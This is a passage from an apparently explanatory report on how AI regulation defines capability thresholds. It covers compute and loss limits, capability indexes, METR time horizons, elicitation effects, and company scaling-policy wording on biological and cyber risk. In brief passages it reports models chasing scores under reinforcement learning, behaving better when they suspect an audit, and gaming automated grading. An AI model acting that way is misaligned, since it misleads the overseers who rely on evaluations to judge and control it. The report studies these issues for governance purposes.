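OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it, so a rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a floor under a model's capabilities but no ceiling. A low loss is therefore a reason to expect a capable model, but regulators also need evidence that the models they allow are not too capable, and a high loss doesn't provide it.

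The examples in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, when companies had just begun using reinforcement learning on a large scale. Anthropic's newer models fit Pachocki's view better. Between June and November 2026, Claude's loss fell from 0.250 in Fable 5 to 0.225 in an unreleased model, while the score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. Ranking the seven Claude models from that period by loss gives the same order as ranking them by score, except for one unreleased model from August.

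In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much AI progress would continue under a limit on training loss. The analysis covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and adjusts for differences in how they split words. Among models with equal loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress (52 percent, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent) would have continued under a fixed limit. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, or whether it would hold under an actual limit, since companies would then put more effort into the later stages of development.

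### Working around a limit

The relation between loss and capability was observed in years when nobody had a reason to keep loss high. A limit on loss would give developers such a reason, and a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target (Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart).

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming a limit on loss. A model that never writes the letter Z gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text with a Z in it, even though the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick. But a company might also have good engineering reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to change how its software divides up words, and either change could raise the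 measured loss. Larsen and colleagues say it may be unclear what counts as gaming the measure. A limit with an exact number can therefore still have borderline cases of compliance.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a company can worsen its pretraining loss at almost no cost, because customers never use the model at that stage. To lower its capability score, it would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results. Using less compute saves money, and a company that stays under a compute limit by inventing better algorithms hasn't cheated. But its model may be as dangerous as the one the limit was meant to prevent.

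| Quantity | When a developer knows it | What it leaves out | Easiest way to stay under a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | Before training | Falling prices, better algorithms | Train more cheaply |
| Training compute | Before training | Better algorithms, time spent reasoning | Train more efficiently |
| Pretraining loss | After pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Do more of the work in later stages |
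| Capability score | After training and testing | Dangers the tests don't cover | Release a weaker model, or hide its abilities |

The easiest quantities to count are the least closely tied to danger. They are also the ones a company can keep low while making its models more capable. The measures further down the table are harder to evade without giving something up, but they are available later and require more judgement about what to test.

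A limit can also change how companies build models. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push them towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In automated audits of four Claude models, average misbehaviour scores fell as the pretrained model got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it suspected it was being audited.

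Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss as a first standard that companies could amend when someone finds a way around it. They worry more that researchers could keep discovering better algorithms that go unused under the limit. A company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the discoveries, could then catch up very quickly.

### Counting an activity instead of a model

Another approach is to limit how much compute a company uses to make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their compute by purpose and publish the share used for each. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent. They argue that with thorough auditing the error could stay around 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat.

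Chip-hours are easy to count, but the plan depends on deciding which of them went to "capabilities activities". Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a definition but say the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect one. Research on making a model follow instructions, for example, could make it both safer and more useful. They therefore ask only that reasonable experts should mostly agree on how the rule classifies an activity, even if they disagree about whether the activity speeds up AI.

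They begin with the simplest rule, which counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Nobody could evade that rule by relabelling a project, but it would restrict safety research and public access to models. So they add exceptions, including narrow categories of safety work and product development, and suggest removing those two exceptions if they prove too hard to judge. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. This gives auditors a way to decide borderline cases, though the concept remains as vague as before.

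They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This keeps auditing manageable, but it is their riskiest simplification. Magic's $500,000 run would be a tiny entry in a large company's records, and a method that cuts training compute fiftyfold could matter more than many larger projects.

### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that regulators should use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and then use other evidence, such as capability tests, to decide what safeguards those models need. Compute suits this purpose because it correlates with capability, developers know it early, and outsiders can verify it. A model flagged by mistake faces some extra testing and paperwork, so companies have less reason to evade this kind of threshold than one that stops them from training.

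Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and much of a model's improvement comes after the main training run. Hooker recommends thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

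Anthropic's disclosure supports Hooker's criticism of fixed numbers. A filter can catch some harmless models and still be useful, but one set at 10<sup>26</sup> missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Heim and Koessler's defence still works if regulators set the threshold low enough to catch every frontier model and accept more false alarms. But regulators would have to keep lowering it as training becomes more efficient, and a threshold low enough to catch Magic's training run would also catch many models that nobody worries about.

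Someone therefore has to keep revising even the most exact threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists which companies the law should cover as one of the choices the state faces.

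## Putting capability on a scale: what the numbers can and cannot support

If a threshold measured what a model can do instead of what went into its training, regulators would not have to keep correcting for better algorithms. Two well-known measures each put models' abilities on a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines benchmark scores into one number. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. A drafter could set a cut-off on either scale as exactly as the European Union set one at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But an exact number may still not support the claims that policymakers base on it, such as "twice as capable" or "progress has doubled".

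### Order, differences and ratios

Finishing places in a race show who beat whom, but not by how much. Celsius temperatures also show how large the differences are. Lengths can also be compared as ratios, since a plank twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to the numbers lose no information.

| Scale | Example | Permitted changes | A claim it supports |
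|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing places | Any that keep the order | A is above B |
| Interval | Celsius temperature | Multiply by a positive number, then add any number | The gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C |
| Ratio | Length | Multiply by a positive number | A is twice B |

A claim is meaningful, in the technical sense, only if no permitted change of scale changes whether it is true. Suppose the temperature is 5°C (41°F) on Monday, 10°C (50°F) on Tuesday and 20°C (68°F) on Wednesday. "Tuesday was twice as hot as Monday" is true of the Celsius figures but false of the Fahrenheit ones, so it is meaningless in this sense. The claim that the temperature rose twice as much from Tuesday to Wednesday as from Monday to Tuesday is true on both scales.

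The threshold "more capable than model M" requires only that models can be ranked by capability. A policy can use it even if nobody can say how much more capable a new model is.

"Progress has doubled" compares two gains. If C<sub>0</sub>, C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> are the best scores at the start, after one year and after two, it means:

C<sub>2</sub> − C<sub>1</sub> = 2 × (C<sub>1</sub> − C<sub>0</sub>)

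Changing the unit and the zero point turns every score C into aC + b. The b cancels in each subtraction and the a multiplies both sides, so the equation still holds. It does not survive an arbitrary stretching of the scale:

| Scores | Start | After one year | After two years | Second gain compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 4 | Twice as large |
| Logarithm (base 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | The same |
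| Square | 1 | 4 | 16 | Four times as large |

All three rows rank the models identically. If a scale supports only an order, no row is more correct than the others, and the question of whether progress has doubled has no answer. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research as progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate. Applying that threshold therefore requires at least an interval scale.

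Lewis (2026) concludes in *General capability* that ordinary benchmark scores can usually rank models but cannot show how far apart they are. Someone who gets six maths questions right out of ten has 50 percent more marks than someone who gets four, but Lewis points out that it would be absurd to call them 50 percent better at maths. The same gain in score can also matter very differently from task to task. An autopilot may be useless until its score is within a fraction of a percent of perfect, while a system that made scientific breakthroughs in even a few percent of its attempts could be transformative.

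### How a capability index works

A benchmark stops distinguishing models once they all score near 100 percent, and a much harder one can't distinguish weak models because they all score near zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. Their method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who took different tests. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

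score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50 percent. If α is 1, a model scores 73 percent when its capability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, 88 percent when it is two units above, and 27 percent when it is one unit below.

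The formula makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose that α is 1 for two benchmarks and that three models take them:

1. Model P takes only the easy benchmark and scores 50 percent. If that benchmark has difficulty 0, P has capability 0.
2. Model Q takes both and scores 88 percent on the easy one, so its capability is 2. It scores 27 percent on the hard one, which must therefore have difficulty 3.
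3. Model R takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50 percent, so its capability is 3.

R is three units above P, and Q is the only link between them. Real scores never fit this neatly, so software searches for the values of α, C and D that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

The benchmark scores do not determine the scale's unit or zero point, so Ho and colleagues set both by assigning difficulty 0 and slope 1 to WinoGrande, an old benchmark of common-sense language questions. On that scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. Epoch has since changed the scale, and Lewis reports that GPT-5 now scores 150. It was never meaningful to say that GPT-5 is 66 percent more capable than GPT-4, because that percentage depends on the choice of zero point. The gap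 between GPT-5 and GPT-4o would still be about five times the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 after the change, which makes the index look like an interval scale.

The capability scale is an interval scale only if the S-shaped curve correctly relates capability to benchmark scores. Suppose a model's successors raise its score on a benchmark from 50 to 73 percent in one year and to 96 percent in the next. Under the formula above, the first gain is one unit and the second is about 2.2, so yearly progress has more than doubled. If scores instead rise in a straight line with capability, the two gains are equal. Both assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lewis reports that Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that levels off at the top and bottom, and it fitted slightly better than the curve, explaining 86.8 percent of the variation in scores against 86.4.

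With dozens of benchmarks, few results depend on one score near its ceiling, and Lewis expects that a different curve would change the gaps between particular models but not the broad picture. Those changes probably matter little to a forecaster interested in the trend over several years, but they matter to a policymaker who has to decide whether the last few models show a doubling. The method also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from being shifted or stretched. Lewis doubts this, and without that assumption the index could only rank models.

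The choice of benchmarks can also affect how fast progress appears. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures but warns that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers automatically and have trained their models hardest. Lewis suggests that part of the 2024 speed-up might come from the tests. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new reasoning benchmarks, and scores on these rise about 1.5 times as steeply with capability as scores on older ones. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration could produce the same pattern.

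Two models with equal index scores may also differ in the ability that a threshold concerns. Claude models, for example, did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse on a benchmark that uses images. The ten best models in the 2025 data were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Their error bars show how far a model's score can move before the fit gets 5 percent worse. These are not confidence intervals, so a rule requiring 95 percent confidence could not use them directly.

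### Measuring ability in hours of human work

An index score of 150 means little to anyone who doesn't follow benchmarks, whereas most people have some idea what eight hours of work involves. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR arrives at a figure in hours:

1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length.
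2. The AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has nearly the same form as the one behind the index:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. When AI models complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

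A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts at the same tasks would not make a model with this pattern reliable.

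Requiring 80 percent reliability shortens the horizon. Since σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x is ln 4, the formula gives:

h<sub>80</sub> = h<sub>50</sub> / 4<sup>1/β</sup>

Huxiu reported time horizons for GPT-6 Astra of 12 hours at 50 percent success and 70 minutes at 80 percent. The first figure nearly matches METR's estimate of 719 minutes for the older Claude Opus 4.6, so both figures may belong to that model. Either way, the horizon at 80 percent is about a tenth of the horizon at 50 percent, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 99 percent horizon would be 19 seconds. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

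Even the 50 percent horizon can be too uncertain to show whether a strong model has crossed a threshold. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That result puts the model above an eight-hour threshold but doesn't settle whether it passed a 40-hour one. The top of the interval is 2.7 doublings above the bottom, or about eleven months of progress if horizons double every four months. The model had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and METR labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

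This interval does not include error in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

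The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the ratios between them stay the same. A threshold based on how fast horizons grow would therefore be less affected by this error than a threshold of 40 hours. Both thresholds could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

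### Hours are not units of ability

Time has a true zero, so "this model's horizon is twice as long" is a meaningful claim about tasks, but treating it as a claim about ability leads to odd results. Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If each minute represented an equal amount of ability, that update would have added more ability than the whole history of AI before it.

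Ho and colleagues found that their index rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the horizon. One year of typical progress adds 0.55 to the index and multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. Progress therefore looks steady when plotted on the index but exponential when plotted in hours, although both charts rank the models in much the same way. Whether progress has doubled can depend on which measure a policy uses.

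Lewis argues that the explosion in time horizons may partly reflect how long people take on harder tasks. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so a steady rise in a model's ability would produce exponentially growing horizons. On this view, a task's length depends on who is doing it. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code.

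Counting doublings instead of hours gives more sensible results, but the steps are still not equal in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose almost evenly outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

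### Running out of tasks

METR has since expanded the set of tasks that Claude Mythos Preview had outgrown. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report evidence from tests of public models. The title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months.

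At that rate, making the longest tasks four times as long gives METR about seven more months. Long tasks are also expensive to time. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The new set avoids much of this expense by estimating how long its longest tasks would take people, but the estimates may contain errors that timing people would have revealed.

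A comment on the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* describes another problem with long tasks. Most work that takes a person more than 16 hours involves colleagues, changing requirements and unwritten knowledge. A tester who removes these to make the task fair and easy to grade ends up with a task unlike most of the long work people do.

The open-ended tasks get closer to such work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for thresholds about automating AI research, since choosing what to study is part of that research. But "useful" also has borderline cases, and a time horizon based on such tasks would depend on the graders' standards as well as on the models.

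### The same model with different software

A language model needs software to supply its input and act on its output. Evaluators must decide which tools to provide, how much memory the model gets and how long it can reason. These decisions are part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and they can change a score more than a new generation of models does.

For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on puzzle games with two kinds of software. The scores compare the number of actions the model needed with the number people needed. The standard software carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, an adapter for OpenAI's system, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

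| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A policy with a 50 percent cut-off would classify the same model differently at medium and high effort if the model runs on the standard software, but with the adapter the model passes easily at every effort setting. The higher scores didn't come from spending more, since at high effort the adapter run cost about $19,000 and the standard run about $41,000.

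OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarizing old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

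OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument that tests should match the way people use a model is sound, and ARC Prize now publishes both results. ARC Prize keeps the standard software because it wants to treat every company's model alike and believes a future AGI should manage without special help. Equal conditions are a good reason to prefer the standard score when ranking models, but the higher score is the relevant one for a safety threshold, since a malicious user can change the software too.

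Drafters therefore have to include elicitation in the definition of a threshold, which is hard to do precisely. A threshold of "at least 50 percent with version 2 of the standard software" is exact but soon out of date. "At least 50 percent with the best available elicitation" stays current, but evaluators can disagree about how hard they have to search for the best. A workable compromise might require evaluators to use at least the settings in the company's own products and to spend a fixed budget looking for better ones.

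METR makes such choices for each model it tests. It tries out software on a small set of practice tasks, checks that the model had enough computing budget, and has several people review runs in which the model may have gamed the grading. Those reviewers can change the scores, so the published horizon depends partly on human judgement, even though software grades most tasks.

### Whether a test measures what it names

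A test has construct validity if it measures the quality that its users take it to measure. This is separate from precision. A bathroom scale can give the same weight to the gram every morning, but that weight does not show whether its owner is fit. Making a test larger improves only its precision.

SWE-bench Verified illustrates the difference. This benchmark uses automated tests to check whether a model's change to a program fixes a real software problem. METR's *Notes* summarize a March 2026 study which found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. If a model passed on 80 percent of the problems, perhaps 40 percent of its work would be acceptable. Adding a thousand similar problems would make the 80 percent estimate more precise, but it would still count changes that the maintainers would reject.

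METR does not treat this result as a limit on what the models can do, because better elicitation or human feedback could improve their work. The study is better evidence about the benchmark than about the models' limits. Passing tests and writing code that a project can use are different abilities, so a threshold defined by usable code but measured by passing tests will trigger too early.

The time horizon has a similar gap. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. Lewis compares the growth of the horizon, from about one hour to five over 2025 and 2026, with METR's studies of how AI affects programmers' speed. The change in those studies was much smaller, from a slowdown of about 20 percent to a speed-up of about 20 percent, with many caveats.

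Lewis uses football to explain why a poor measure can still be useful for ranking. Faster runners tend, other things equal, to be better footballers, so sprint times are some evidence of who is better. But running 10 percent faster does not mean a player is 10 percent better at football. Similarly, a test weakly linked to ability can support the claim that a model is "probably more capable than model M", but "twice as capable" requires test scores to match ability almost perfectly.

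### What more testing would settle

Suppose a policy applies to any model with a 50 percent time horizon of at least 40 hours. Testing Claude Mythos Preview on more long tasks would help to decide whether it meets this threshold. Statistical error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so about four times as many informative tasks would halve the interval's width on a logarithmic scale. If the centre of the interval stayed the same, it would run from about 14 to 35 hours, and the model would fall below the threshold. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. The new estimates generally lay within the old intervals, so statistical error seems reasonably well understood.

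Timing more people would reduce the error in the estimated task lengths. Further elicitation can raise a model's score, but it can't rule out a better method being found later, so a score below the threshold is always weaker evidence than a score above it. Trials in real workplaces or laboratories could show how well the test predicts the ability that matters. Those trials would need different tasks and graders from the ones used in the test.

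No amount of test results can show whether the policy should require success 50% or 80% of the time, or whether the standard worker should be a contractor or someone who knows the code. The drafter has to choose, as when making any vague term precise, and can specify both choices exactly.

Choosing the scale for a claim about doubling is harder, because a poor choice can make the claim true or false for reasons unrelated to AI. Early thermometer makers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers filled with them gave different readings for the same temperature difference. Lewis notes that scientists reached a better scale by repeatedly refining their theory and instruments together. AI has no comparable theory yet, and its measures differ far more than the two liquids did, since one rises in a straight line while another grows exponentially. Policymakers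 can get a definite answer about whether progress has doubled by naming the index or the logarithm of the time horizon as the official scale, but another reasonable scale could give a different answer for the same models.

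## How scaling policies word the line and what evidence counts

AI companies rarely use a capability index or a time horizon to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Their scaling policies, which tie safeguards to capability thresholds, describe each dangerous ability in a sentence or two, and someone at the company has to judge whether a model fits the description. The current policies at three leading companies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 text in September 2026.

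### The wording on biological weapons

All three companies have a threshold for models that help people without rare expertise or large resources to cause harm with biological weapons.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High") | Google DeepMind ("uplift level 1") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "Novice" actors | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
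| Compared with | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Result | Chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential" for catastrophe | Known biological or chemical threats | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

The terms that describe people are the easiest to narrow. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate STEM degree, and OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". A computer science graduate fits Anthropic's example but may lack the "relevant" background for OpenAI. Google DeepMind's phrase concerns resources rather than knowledge, so it covers a virologist with little money but may exclude a wealthy amateur.

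The words for the amount of help, "significantly" and "meaningful", come with no such examples and no numbers. Google DeepMind uses no adjective of degree. On a literal reading, any increase in expected harm meets its threshold if the harm is severe, so the vagueness is in "severe". In April 2026 the company added a lower threshold for harm that is "significant but not severe". In the post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organization GovAI objects that the framework does not explain the difference in practice. The difference matters to evaluators because Google assesses the model against each level separately in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

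OpenAI comes closest to defining severity with a number. It counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves legal definitions to separate compliance documents. For comparison, California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

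Anthropic's footnotes do narrow its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. A model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The footnotes explain four of these terms:

- A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes.
- "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
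- The "small number" of specialists might be in the hundreds.
- Catastrophic harm means consequences comparable to those of Covid-19 or worse.

These notes remove a lot of ambiguity. For example, with a 2023 baseline, help that GPT-4 already gave that year doesn't count as new, though it would under OpenAI's 2021 baseline. "Hundreds" and "comparable" still have borderline cases, but they leave a drafter much less to argue about than "significantly help" does.

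Anthropic has also changed which weapons count. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, without specifying how much damage they had to be able to do. The current threshold drops radiological and nuclear weapons and adds the words about catastrophe. A model that helped a novice make enough poison to kill one person arguably met the old wording but would not meet the new one.

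### The wording on cyberattack

Anthropic has no capability threshold for cyberattack. In 2025 it listed cyber operations as an ability that might call for stronger safeguards, but said the exact threshold was not yet clear, partly because the same ability could help defenders. Its 2026 table still has no row for cyber operations. Omitting the threshold avoids a vague one, but gives outsiders nothing specific to hold the company to.

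OpenAI has two thresholds for cyber capability. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches "Critical" if, without human intervention, it can develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

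A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and warns that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything. The second complaint is about where the line is, and it depends on whether the threshold requires automation. OpenAI introduces automation with "including by", so it may be only one example of removing a bottleneck. It would be easy to choose between those readings, but harder to decide when a target is "reasonably" hardened.

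A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift" in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Uplift is sufficient only if it would cause that much harm, so evaluators have to estimate how much harm a given amount of help would cause. A hacking test can measure the help, but the estimate of harm also depends on how many people would attack and how well their targets could respond.

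### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers have measured something close to "significantly help a novice" in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, run between June and August 2025. One group could use AI models of that period, and the other had only the internet. The tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

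| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core set of tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core set could easily have arisen by chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the models had not substantially helped people complete complex laboratory work but may have provided a modest benefit.

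Only nine people in the trial completed the core set, so its estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. A rough calculation from the trial's figures puts the effect on the completion rate anywhere between a fall of 9 percentage points and a rise of 6. A rise of 6 points would nearly double the completion rate, so the result doesn't rule out help that many people would call significant.

A larger trial would narrow that range but would not show what "significantly" means in a policy. Statisticians call a difference significant when chance alone would rarely produce it, however small it is. With about 10,000 novices in each group, a trial would probably detect a rise from 6.6 to 7.6 percent. Whether that extra percentage point matters depends on how many people are trying to build a weapon. It would mean about ten more successes among 1,000 people, but most likely no more among five.

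Whether AI's help counts as significant can also depend on whether people express the effect as a ratio or a difference. A rise from 1 to 3 percent triples the success rate but adds only two percentage points. Even if a perfect trial showed that AI made success exactly 1.4 times as likely, two officials who accepted the figure could disagree about whether the help was significant.

The trial also tested only part of what the policies describe. A novice who can grow cells and assemble a harmless virus still has to obtain dangerous materials and release a weapon. AI might be more helpful or less helpful with those steps than with laboratory work.

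### When a company cannot rule a capability out

The evidence will often be inconclusive, so a policy needs a rule for those cases. The rule can require added safeguards only once the company has shown that a model crossed the threshold, or whenever the company cannot show that the model is below it. Inconclusive test results would lead to added safeguards under the second rule but not the first.

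Anthropic's 2025 policy adopted the cautious rule that if the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. The policy took effect on 14 May, and eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which protect against misuse and against theft of the model by attackers other than states. For every earlier model, the company had clearly ruled out crossing the biological weapons threshold. It concluded that it could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model crossed the threshold.

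Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under its ordinary safeguards, scored about 1.7 times as high. The trial used written plans as a proxy, while the one Hong and colleagues ran that summer used laboratory work, which may be why the first trial looked more alarming. Anthropic's rule required it to act on doubt, and there was doubt in May 2025, so Hong and colleagues' result doesn't show that the company made a mistake.

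A simple calculation shows how much doubt should be enough. Suppose that evaluators put the probability that a model is dangerous at *p*, that unnecessary safeguards cost C, and that leaving a dangerous model unprotected costs L. Omitting the safeguards has an expected cost of *p*L, and adding them wastes (1 − *p*)C on average. The company should therefore act when:

*p* > C / (C + L)

If missing a danger is 19 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the company should act when the probability of danger reaches 5 percent. Waiting until 95 percent would make sense only if the unnecessary safeguards were 19 times as bad as the missed danger. For weapons that could kill thousands of people, acting at 5 percent is much easier to defend.

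The cautious rule helps with vagueness as well as ignorance. If a model is a true borderline case of "significantly help", nobody can show that it falls below the threshold, however many trials they run, so a company that must show this to avoid the safeguards will have to adopt them. But "cannot rule out" has borderline cases too, since nobody can rule anything out with complete certainty. Unless the policy sets a limit on acceptable doubt, such as 5 percent, two careful evaluators could look at the same results and disagree about whether enough doubt remains to require the safeguards.

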